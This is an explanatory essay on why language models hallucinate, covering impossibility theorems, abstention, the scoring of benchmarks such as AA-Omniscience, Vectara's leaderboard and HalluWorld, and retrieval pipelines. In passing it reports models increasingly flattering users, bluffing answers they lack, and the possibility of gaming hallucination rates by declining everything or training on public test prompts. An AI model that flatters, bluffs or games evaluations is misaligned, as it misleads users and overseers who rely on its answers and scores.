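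Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between the singleton rate and hallucination on very simple models that choose each item in a film record based on the one before it. They varied the singleton rate, which is the share of film facts that appeared only once in the training data. As it rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The hallucination rate stayed below the singleton rate, which the bound permits because miscalibration also rose.

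### Breaking calibration

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gives too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up would reduce the training loss, so training isn't finished. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this rescaling, and this slope is zero at a minimum.

Post-training optimizes for different things than pretraining does. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. This is why the preprint says that hallucinations are inevitable only for "base models", meaning models that have only been through pretraining. Its counterexample is a program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. The program gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for any question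 outside its range.

The Nature article's statement that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated" refers to calibration in the theorem's sense, which concerns how a model spreads probability over texts. It is not a recommendation to make models overconfident. People usually want a different kind of calibration, in which a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The model that always answers "I don't know" to questions about birthdays is as miscalibrated as possible in the theorem's sense, but it is never overconfident.

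A model whose calibration has been broken is no longer guaranteed to make errors, but it can still make them. Vempala, who presented the work of Kalai and colleagues in a December 2025 talk, argues that post-training damages calibration in an unhelpful way when it penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

Miao and Kearns tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models. They fine-tuned small Transformers on synthetic biographies and repeated some of the training examples to make the models overconfident about them. Repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times at the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40 percent in T5-Small. In two GPT-2 models, repetition helped only at the start of training, where it cut hallucination by 8 to 10 percent. Because the models were small and old and the people were invented, the result is better evidence for the theory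 than for the technique. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. They call the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data "innovation". In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data doesn't by itself prevent this. A model that only repeats its training data never hallucinates.

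This conclusion assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned addition can correctly state a sum it has never seen. For arbitrary facts, though, the result is useful to a designer because it suggests that miscalibration helps only if it stops the model from stating facts that nobody gave it.

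The rare-fact bound covers only models built from a fixed set of training examples, so it doesn't cover a system that looks facts up, because each retrieved page adds information to that set. Theorem 1 still applies, since it covers any way of generating text, but a page with the right date makes that date easy to recognize, which lowers errᵢᵢᵥ. Kalai and colleagues say that some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will still have no answer to find.

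### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its architecture or training data. They define a "formal world" in which every possible string of text is a question with exactly one correct answer. In that world, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

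One impossibility proof uses diagonalization, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of models, such as all those that run in polynomial time, and a numbered list of all questions. It defines the correct answer to question 0 as anything other than model 0's reply, the correct answer to question 1 as anything other than model 1's reply, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

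A small change to the definition of a correct answer makes every model wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to each question is now one that differs from the replies of every model whose number is no higher than the question's. Model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every later question. Xu and colleagues also apply the argument to each computable model individually, so the result covers models that are not on a list.

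The proof needs an infinite set of questions and the freedom to choose the correct answers after seeing what the models say. It depends mostly on the second requirement, which a question about Adam Kalai's birthday doesn't meet, because the date was fixed long before DeepSeek-V3 was trained and doesn't depend on the model's answer. Xu and colleagues reason that the result carries over to the real world because the formal world is part of it. This step is weak because the theorem shows only that some set of correct answers would prove each model wrong, not that those are the correct answers to anything people ask.

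The impossibility theorems also come with concrete examples, such as listing every string of n characters over a two-letter alphabet. The number of strings doubles with each added character, so a model limited to polynomial time can't finish the list. The limit is real, but the model could say that the list is too long.

In their discussion, Xu and colleagues call their main theorem "inapplicable" to models that draw on outside knowledge, such as a database, because these models get information about the correct answers from a source other than training examples. They also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

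### Replies to the diagonal argument

Bowen Xu (a different Xu) makes three objections in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). First, not every error is a hallucination. Second, real inputs have a maximum length, so the number of possible questions is finite and a large enough training set could in theory cover them all. Third, a question can have many correct answers, and "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong one.

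Later versions of the proof partly answer the third objection. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) allows a set of correct answers to each question, and the diagonal argument still works, provided the set can exclude whatever the model says. If "I don't know" is always acceptable, the argument fails for a model that says nothing else. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that saying "I don't know" also avoids another impossibility theorem, by Bastounis. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and acknowledges that it presumes a ground truth defined outside the list of models.

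The most direct reply is that the theorem is true but may matter little in practice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. If each question on an infinite list comes up half as often as the one before, all the questions after the first 20 together come up about once in a million times. A model could get all of these infinitely many questions wrong, and users would rarely see one of the errors.

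Some training method can provably push the probability of hallucination as low as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are, provided that the training answers are all acceptable, the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions, and there are enough of them. The proof uses a program that memorizes question-and-answer pairs and returns a blank for any question it hasn't stored.

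The amount of data that counts as "enough" grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁷¹ possible strings of 50 characters, far more than the trillions of tokens in a training collection. Suzuki and colleagues admit that the requirement is huge and don't recommend the program. They want to show that when a real model hallucinates, the cause is its data or algorithm, not computability. That seems right, but it gives developers no practical method. It is also consistent with the rare-fact bound, which likewise shrinks once the training data cover nearly every question users ask.

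*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines what remains impossible once a system is allowed to abstain. In a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, a program can search for proofs, answering "yes" when it proves a statement and "no" when it refutes one. But some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, and on those the search never ends. Imamura shows that a program that always stops and replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know" cannot correctly answer every statement that the theory settles. If it is never wrong, it must sometimes reply "I don't know" to a statement that the theory can prove or refute.

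This limit disappears in simpler fields such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can settle every statement. Xu and colleagues still list this arithmetic among the tasks where hallucination is guaranteed, because the algorithm takes too long for any model with a realistic time limit. Such a model could still avoid false answers by declining to answer when it doesn't have time to settle a statement.

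Bowen Xu also argues that hallucinations are inevitable. In an open world, the future need not resemble the past, so any system that generalizes will sometimes be wrong. He rejects answering "I don't know" to everything unfamiliar as a solution, because nobody wants a machine that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, but won't say what 1 × 2 is. The general point is sound and applies to people too, but the example works against it, because the answer follows logically from what the machine knows and so carries no risk of error. The argument also doesn't establish how often errors must occur.

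### How the definitions decide the result

The results differ in what they count as a hallucination, and especially in how they treat a model that declines.

| Result | What counts as a hallucination | How "I don't know" counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kalai and colleagues | Any text in a chosen set of plausible errors | Valid |
| Das and Srivastava | Any statement that never occurs in the source of the training data | A hallucination unless it occurs in that source |
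| Xu and colleagues | Any answer except the single correct one | A hallucination by the formal definition, though their discussion exempts a model that never answers |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Any answer outside the question's acceptable set | Depends on the set |
| Imamura | A wrong "yes" or "no" | Not a hallucination |

The hallucination rate of Suzuki and colleagues' memorizing program depends on how blank replies are counted. If a blank counts as an error, the program needs an astronomical number of examples before its hallucination rate is small. If a blank counts as abstaining, it never hallucinates, even if it has seen only one correct example, though it would then be almost useless.

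The claim that hallucination "cannot be engineered out" is true only of a system that must answer every question, including questions about facts it has no access to. Kalai and colleagues refute it for systems that may decline to answer, using a program with a database and a calculator.

Even that counterexample assumes the database is correct. The statistical theorems also assume error-free training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real data to make more errors.

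## Why measured hallucination rates disagree

In two prominent hallucination tests in late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked better on the one where its hallucination rate was much higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), an announcement from a company that benchmarks AI models, gives it a rate of 48 percent, one of the three lowest among the models tested. Vectara, which sells software for retrieval and for detecting hallucinations, measured a rate above 10 percent, a weak result compared with the 3.3 percent of the leader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

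The figures are compatible. Artificial Analysis asked the model hard factual questions and gave it nothing to consult, while Vectara gave it articles to summarize. The two companies also used different judges, treated refusals differently, and divided the number of hallucinations by different totals. Any of these choices can change a model's rate even if the model stays the same.

### What a rate is a share of

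Vectara's test has 7,731 articles, from news stories to chip manuals, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The model has to summarize each one in at most a fifth of its length, using only what the article contains and drawing no inferences. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail, so it measures faithfulness to the article, and adding even a true fact from the model's memory breaks the rules.

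Vectara gives each summary a single verdict, so a summary with one wrong digit counts the same as one with ten invented paragraphs. Longer summaries are also more likely to fail because they contain more claims that could be wrong. A model that writes short summaries can therefore score better than one that writes thorough ones, even if both make errors at the same rate per claim. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, so readers can take length into account.

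A model may also reply that it is unable to summarize an article. Vectara leaves those articles out of the rate and reports separately how many the model answered. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles but refuses to summarize 5 of those 10. Its rate falls from 10 percent to 5 out of 95, or 5.3 percent. Vectara's chart of the best 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95 percent of the articles, so this model would just qualify.

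Refusing doesn't help on FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark that also checks answers against a supplied document. Judge models first decide whether the response does what the user asked, then whether the document supports it. An evasive response fails the first step even if it is entirely accurate. A cautious model can therefore look better on Vectara's leaderboard than on FACTS Grounding, although both measure faithfulness to a text.

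SimpleQA Verified measures factuality by having models answer 1,000 questions from memory. Researchers at Google selected the questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA and corrected them. The headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. F1 rewards knowledge and penalizes bad guesses in one number, so readers have to use the underlying counts to calculate how often a model states something false.

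For longer work, the unit can be a whole document. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis has models carry out 120 legal tasks and gives no credit for work that contains a "material" hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This scoring rule probably matches what a law firm cares about better than a count of claims does, but graders also have to decide which false statements matter, and they can disagree.

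Some evaluations count errors without a denominator. The software researcher Martin Monperrus asks models for his own biography and counts the false facts. GPT-5.1 produced two, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano produced none. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognized person of that name. Monperrus accepts this as correct and calls the missing biography "a different kind of failure". A count of zero can therefore mean either a long, accurate biography or no biography. Monperrus is an unusually good judge, though, because he knows the answers.

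### AA-Omniscience worked through

Sonnet 4.5's 48 percent comes from the AA-Omniscience test (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), and readers easily misunderstand its denominator. Its questions have short, exact answers that only an expert would know. The model has no documents or tools and is prompted to answer only if it is confident. A grading model then compares the response with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades.

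One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that admits to not knowing the value counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three published measures are:

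accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right. Because it excludes correct answers, it shows how a model behaves when it doesn't have the answer, not how often the model is wrong. The table applies several measures to three invented models. Each model is asked 100 questions and gives no partial answers.

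| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Wrong | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Declined | 10 | 50 | 94 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 22% | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 24% | 4% | 17% |
| Hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience | 69% | 4% | 1% |
| Net score in AA-Omniscience | 46 | 46 | 4 |
| F1, as in SimpleQA Verified | 72% | 64% | 9% |

Models A and B have the same net score, but A's hallucination rate is about 18 times B's. A gets 20 more questions right than B and 20 more wrong, and these cancel in the net score. Ranking models this way means assuming that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If each error subtracted three points instead of one, A would score 2 and B would score 42. A ranks higher on F1. Someone looking up drug doses should choose B, although A might be a reasonable choice for drafting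 pub quiz questions.

Real models differ in much the same way. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' results page for the current version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67. The difference is the share of wrong answers, about 12 per 100 questions. Fable 5.2 failed to get 21 questions per 100 right, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4 percent, so it gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy.

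When Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one 57 percent of the time, while Argon almost never does. Across all the questions, Fable 5.2 was wrong on about one in eight and got more right than any other model on the page, so a reader who saw only the 57 percent might mistakenly conclude that it is wrong more often than right.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26 percent (the announcement also gives it as 28). Its accuracy was only 16 percent, so out of 100 questions it failed to answer 84 correctly, and a 26 percent rate implies that about 22 of those were wrong answers.

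Very small models can do well on this measure by declining to answer. On the current page, LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8 percent, behind two Google models. Its name suggests that it has under 2 billion weights. An older copy of the page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, ranked the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B first, with 1 percent. Models of this size can't store many expert facts, so rates that low almost certainly mean they declined nearly every question, as Model C did.

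Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of the net score. A model that abstained on every question would get 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested, though even the most cautious of those models attempted 42 percent of the questions. The best models now score far above 0, so abstaining on every question would no longer produce a competitive net score, but it would still produce a perfect hallucination rate.

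That matters because the rate counts toward the company's more widely read overall score, the Intelligence Index, which gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10 percent and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 percent. A model that declined every question would get all 5 points for not hallucinating. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the index to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent. Argon scored 53, which is 23 points above Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash line. With the present weights, a lower hallucination rate can account for at most 5 of those points.

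This denominator can also make the hallucination rate rise when a model learns more. Suppose Model B learns 40 of the 50 answers it used to decline and is otherwise unchanged. It now gets 88 questions right and 2 wrong, and declines 10. Its hallucination rate rises from 4 percent to 2/12, or 17 percent, though it makes the same errors as before. A developer who added facts to a model and watched only this rate would think the change had made the model worse.

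There is a good reason to leave correct answers out of the rate, though. If we add 100 easy questions to a 100-question test and every model gets them right, each model's share of wrong answers falls by half and its net score rises, but its hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience doesn't change. Padding the test with easy questions therefore can't make models look more honest. The rate seems well designed for measuring whether a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. But users can't work out from the rate alone how many false statements to expect, because that also depends on how many of their questions the model can answer.

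The rate is imperfect even as a measure of bluffing. Artificial Analysis describes a hallucination here as a wrong answer where the model should have refused or admitted that it didn't know, but a model that learned a mistaken fact thoroughly may have no sign that it should decline. Partial answers count in the denominator but not the numerator, so a model could lower its rate by giving vaguer answers when unsure, if the grader accepted some of them as partially correct. The models are also instructed to answer only when confident, so a user who asks the question without that instruction may get more guesses.

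### Judges

Grading in AA-Omniscience is fairly easy because the grader only has to check whether two answers match, such as "28.0" and "24.8" for the heating value of coke. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more than the three alternatives they tried. The remaining difficulty is mostly in separating partial answers from incorrect ones, which directly affects the hallucination rate.

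Vectara's detector has no reference answer, so it checks whether the article supports the summary. Tamber et al. (2025), in a paper on Vectara's own work, describe the leaderboard's original detector and FaithJudge, a second method they developed because of the original's limitations. FaithJudge gives a judge model examples of hallucinations that people have labelled in other models' responses to the same article. With these examples, the judge agreed with people notably more often than existing automated methods did, which implies that the earlier automated verdicts contained a fair number of errors.

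Such errors don't simply add noise. Suppose that a detector catches 80 percent of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. If a model's true rate is r, the measured rate is

0.80 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r)

With these accuracy figures, a true rate of 10 percent produces a measured rate of 12.5 percent, which is fairly close. A true rate of 3 percent produces a measured rate of 7.3 percent, and two-thirds of the flagged summaries are false alarms. If the developer then reduces the true rate from 3 percent to 1 percent, the measured rate only falls to 5.8 percent. The accuracy figures are invented, but any detector with false alarms has the same problem, and it gets worse as models improve. Leaderboard rates of 3 and 4 percent may depend more on the detector's errors than on how often the two models hallucinate.

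A judge model may also make the same errors as the model it grades. If both picked up the same popular myth in training, the judge will mark the myth as correct. A reference answer mostly prevents this, because the judge can compare the response with the reference instead of relying on its own training. The protection is incomplete in AA-Omniscience, where an automated agent writes the questions and answers from authoritative documents. If the agent misreads a document, its mistake becomes the reference answer, and the judge marks correct responses wrong.

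Evaluators often use judges from several developers to reduce bias toward any one model family. Artificial Analysis does this for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, drawing its judges from panels of three models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. AA-Omniscience has a single grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which also grades OpenAI's own models, but there is little room for favouritism because it checks answers against a reference answer.

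A panel of judges doesn't help if the judges can't check the sources. In AA-Briefcase, the judges never see the source files that a submission cites, so their instructions are to assess whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", not whether the sources say what the submission claims. An invented reference in the right format would pass. The rule is sensible given that limit, and AA-Briefcase doesn't claim to measure hallucination, but a good score on it is no evidence that a model's citations are real.

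### When the test changes

On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview, by then the grader of AA-Omniscience, with GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes the effect as small. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. But the same update also changed the graders of two other tests and revised a fourth test, so these figures don't isolate the effect on AA-Omniscience. Hallucination rate also has a weight of only 5 percent in the index at present, so a 10-point change in a model's rate moves the index by half a point. Individual hallucination rates could therefore have changed noticeably without affecting the overall ranking.

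In October, Artificial Analysis also replaced the question set, reducing it from 6,000 questions to 3,000 in version 1.1. It removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable and that most models score lower on the new one. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67 percent and a net score of 43 on the old version, while Fable 5.2 had 79 percent and 67 on the new one. Because the new set is harder, these scores suggest that Anthropic made a real improvement, but the difference between them doesn't measure its size.

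Removing easy questions from a benchmark can lower a model's net score without changing its hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. If the benchmark drops 40 of the questions it got right, its net score falls from 40 to 0. Its hallucination rate stays at 50 percent, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model got wrong or declined. The new and corrected questions can still change the rate.

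Correcting the answer key matters most for the best models. On 3,000 questions, Model B would have 60 wrong answers. If the key is wrong on 1 percent of the questions, or 30, B might answer 15 of them correctly and be marked wrong. Those 15 would be a quarter of its apparent hallucinations. Model A would have 660 wrong answers, so a similar number of bad labels would hardly affect its rate. Incorrect labels were one reason for making SimpleQA Verified.

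By comparison, chance is a minor problem. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each, and their net scores barely changed. There is also little sign that developers have trained their models on the new set's public questions. When version 1.1 came out, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points. If that gap widens in later models, the public scores will be suspect.

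Vectara's leaderboard went through a similar change. Its first dataset had 1,000 articles, and by 2025 the leading models' scores on it were so close that the test could hardly distinguish them. The new dataset has longer and more technical articles, and Vectara reports much higher rates on it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, newly released at the time, had a rate of 13.6 percent and missed the top 25. The increase comes from the harder articles, so a chart that joined the old and new figures would wrongly show hallucination getting suddenly worse.

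Re-running an old test on new models avoids this problem. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report from November 2026, describes a large Stanford study that did this. Owen Queen and a colleague chose 50 widely cited behaviours of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the behaviours had practically disappeared from the new models, after about 16 months on average. The newest models hardly ever cited nonexistent papers, which used to be the best-known kind of hallucination. Three faults had grown worse, including the tendency to flatter the user.

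Published rates of invented references for models from 2023 or 2024 are therefore likely to be out of date. The result shouldn't be generalized to all hallucination. References are easy to check and invented ones have drawn a lot of criticism, so developers had both the means and the motive to fix the problem. The prompts had also been public for some time, and some developers may have trained on them or similar ones. Models would then do well on the old prompts before the underlying fault was fixed.

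### Worlds with known answers

Another way to avoid faulty answer keys and unreliable judges is to test models in a world simple enough for a program to track completely. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) built such a test from their unified definition of hallucination, which judges claims against a stated reference world. They control what is true, what the model is shown and which source should take precedence in a conflict, and can change each one separately.

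HalluWorld has three kinds of world. The first is a set of small grids, like a simple video game, with rooms, doors, fires and floods. The second is chess. The software starts from positions in real puzzles and plays 14 random legal moves, so that a model can't rely on remembered games. In the third, a model reads the record of a software agent working in a Linux terminal. In the grids and in chess, software computes the right answers from the state of the game. The terminal questions have a fixed answer format, and scoring uses rules instead of a judge model.

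The questions, 839 about the grids, 350 about chess and 529 about the terminals, fall into five categories. Perceptual questions are about something directly in view. Memory questions require keeping track of changes, and causal questions require predicting what would happen next. Uncertainty questions often can't be answered from the available evidence, in which case the model should say so. Chess has no uncertainty questions because the board is always fully visible. Compound questions require combining information from several places. Every question calls for one short answer, so the denominator is the number of questions.

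These are the overall shares of wrong answers for five of the models:

| Model | Grids | Chess | Terminals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| o4-mini | 7.4% | 5.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

Even with the definition held constant, models rank differently in different worlds. Opus 4.6 does slightly better than o4-mini in the grids and far worse at chess. Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-4o in the first two worlds and loses to it in the third. So benchmarks disagree partly because models have uneven abilities, not only because definitions and scoring differ. A model's average on one set of tasks is a poor predictor of how it will do on another.

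Error rates by category are more informative than the averages. In the grids, GPT-5.5 got 25.3 percent of the causal questions wrong, but only 0.4 percent of the perceptual questions and 0.1 percent of the uncertainty questions. In the terminals, uncertainty questions were by far the hardest, with an error rate of 23.1 percent. A developer who tested abstention only in the grids would conclude that the problem was solved, but the model would overclaim on nearly a quarter of such questions in a realistic log.

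A model's error rate also depends on the format of its input. GPT-4o-mini's error rate was 18.8 percent when the software described the grid as a list of objects and 39.5 percent when it drew the grid in text characters. Written notices inside the world could also increase errors, even when they were accurate. Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0 percent of the time on one level with an accurate notice board, compared with 28.4 percent without one. When the researchers swapped two pieces in a line of text that accompanied a chess board, GPT-5.5's errors rose from 0.3 to 4.0 percent, even though the board itself was still correct. These results are useful to people who design systems around a model, because they control the format and the extra text.

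Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. It improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy in the terminals from 79.2 to as much as 86.2 percent, but raised its causal errors in the grids from 19.7 to 24.0 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a longer simulation gives the model more chances to invent intermediate steps. Their comparison of reasoning models with standard ones is also uneven, as they acknowledge, because in the terminal test the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens and the standard models only 256.

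HalluWorld gets its clean labels by using a narrow range of questions. Its grids and chess positions contain no facts about people, medicine or law, so it can't show whether a model would invent Adam Kalai's birthday. Its short answers don't have to be split into claims, but many users meet hallucinations in long texts. Some of the errors it measures also look more like weak reasoning. Most people would say that a model that miscalculates a chess position plays chess badly, but under Liu and colleagues' definition it has hallucinated, because it has made a false claim about the reference world.

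The terminals are the most realistic of the three worlds, but their answer key is the least reliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and answers there, using records of how the files had changed. The researchers kept only the questions that GPT-5.4 also rated as fully answerable and hard. If GPT-5.4 misread a record, its error became part of the answer key. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, came first on the terminal test. It also came first in the grids and in chess, so its lead is probably real, but the terminal results alone can't show how much of that lead comes from reading the records the way GPT-5.4 did.

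## Retrieval and web search

A system with retrieval has to find the right article before the model can use it, which places it between AA-Omniscience, where the model has no sources, and Vectara's test, where the model is given the right article. Retrieval works very well for short factual questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1 percent for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search on SimpleQA, whose answer key is probably wrong on about 3 percent of questions. On the harder questions collected for *HALLUHARD*, the best system tested had a hallucination rate of 30 percent.

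### From the question to the citation

Suppose a user has been asking an assistant about Adam Kalai's research and then types "When was he born?" A search engine has no access to the earlier conversation, so the model or a separate program must first rewrite the question as a query such as "Adam Tauman Kalai date of birth".

Many assistants also let the model decide whether to search. If the model wrongly treats the birthday as something it knows, it never searches, and no later step can help. This may happen most with obscure facts. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared invented artworks and research papers with obscure real ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to hallucinate about the obscure ones. HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, calls this a "dangerous middle zone", where the model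 has seen traces of the subject in training and fills in the missing details with likely ones. A model that decides whether to search in the same way it decides whether to answer would skip searches on the obscure subjects where it most needs them.

The search runs over an index, which may cover the web or only a company's files. Software usually splits the documents into short passages. Keyword search looks for passages that share words with the query. Embedding search uses a model to turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, or vectors, q and d, and favours the passages with the highest cosine similarity:

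sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction, so the two texts are usually about similar things, but the passage may not answer the question. A page about another Adam Kalai, or one that gives the date of Kalai's doctorate, could easily score higher than a long CV that gives his birthday on one line.

An embedding search also returns the nearest passages, however poor the match, unless the developer sets a minimum score. If no page in the index gives the birthday, the model still receives several pages about Kalai and has to detect that the date is missing. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested a similar situation by asking 204 questions about a metric that the target document doesn't contain, to see whether models would invent evidence for it. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4 percent. Claude Fable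 5, running as an agent, scored 100 percent, so the better systems can largely avoid this failure. A page with a plausible date for the wrong person probably causes more errors than a page with no date.

After the search, a ranking step picks a few of the candidates and discards the rest. For example, the program that Fan and colleagues built to grade answers does its own retrieval. Each search returns five candidate sources, but the program typically opens at most two web pages and one PDF. It can search up to five times for each claim. It then cuts the texts into blocks and keeps only the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words. If the decisive sentence is on a page the program didn't open, the program can't use it to grade the claim. A developer can raise these limits, but more text costs more to process and includes more irrelevant material that the model can confuse with the answer.

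The software then inserts the chosen passages into the model's input beside the question. A passage can lose its meaning without the rest of the page. "He was born on 12 March" is misleading if the previous paragraph, now missing, introduced somebody else. Search snippets, the few lines a search engine shows under each result, are worse. SAFE, an older automatic fact-checker, relies on them, and Fan and colleagues point out that it can reject a true claim because the supporting sentence is elsewhere on the page. It can also accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it.

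A model can misread a passage even when retrieval finds the right one, as in Brunello's Eiffel Tower example. Vectara's leaderboard tests how well models read the passages they are given, separately from retrieval.

Finally, the model attaches a citation. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model recommends the SimpleQA test and correctly cites the paper that introduced it, but adds that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper exists would miss the error. Software can rule out invented sources by letting the model cite only pages that the search returned, but this doesn't ensure that those pages support the claim.

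If each of these six steps works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six work only 74 percent of the time. The answer may still be right when a step fails, because the model may have learned it in training, but the citation is then likely to be wrong.

### When the page and the model's memory disagree

A retrieved passage sometimes conflicts with what the model learned, for example by giving a different date. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that models tend to favour what they learned, so finding the right page may not help. But models can also defer too readily to bad text, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did with the misleading text beside HalluWorld's chess boards.

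Whether a model makes fewer errors by always following a retrieved page over its own memory depends on how good its memory is. Suppose retrieved pages give the right birthday 90 percent of the time, and mistakes in the pages are unrelated to mistakes in the model's memory. For obscure researchers, the model might remember the right date 20 percent of the time. Out of 100 such questions, only the page is right in 72 and only the memory is right in 2, so the model should follow the page. For celebrities, the model might remember the right date 95 percent of the time. Then only the page is right in 4.5 out of 100 and only the memory is right in 9.5, so always following the page would introduce about twice as many errors as it removed.

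No fixed rule is best for both groups. The system would have to estimate how reliable the page is and how reliable the model's memory is on that particular question, which requires good calibration. A model's memory stops where its training data stop, so the system should usually trust a recent page over the model's memory about who holds an office, however confident the model is. When the system can't settle a conflict, it can show the user both dates and where each came from.

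The assumption that the mistakes are unrelated is also optimistic. If a popular website has the wrong birthday, the model may learn the date from that site during training and later retrieve the same page as confirmation. The two copies of the mistake then look like good evidence, and the system has no disagreement to signal that something is wrong.

Some users want to know what a document contains, whether or not it is accurate. A lawyer who asks what a contract provides wants the terms as written, even if they contain an obvious mistake. In that case, a developer should have the system give the document priority over the model's own knowledge, and might have it add a note about the suspected mistake.

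### How HalluHard tests cited answers

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about law, research and medicine and 200 about coding. Experts in each field reviewed the questions. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. The research questions draw on the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. The medical questions come from published clinical guidelines.

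Each conversation has three turns. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

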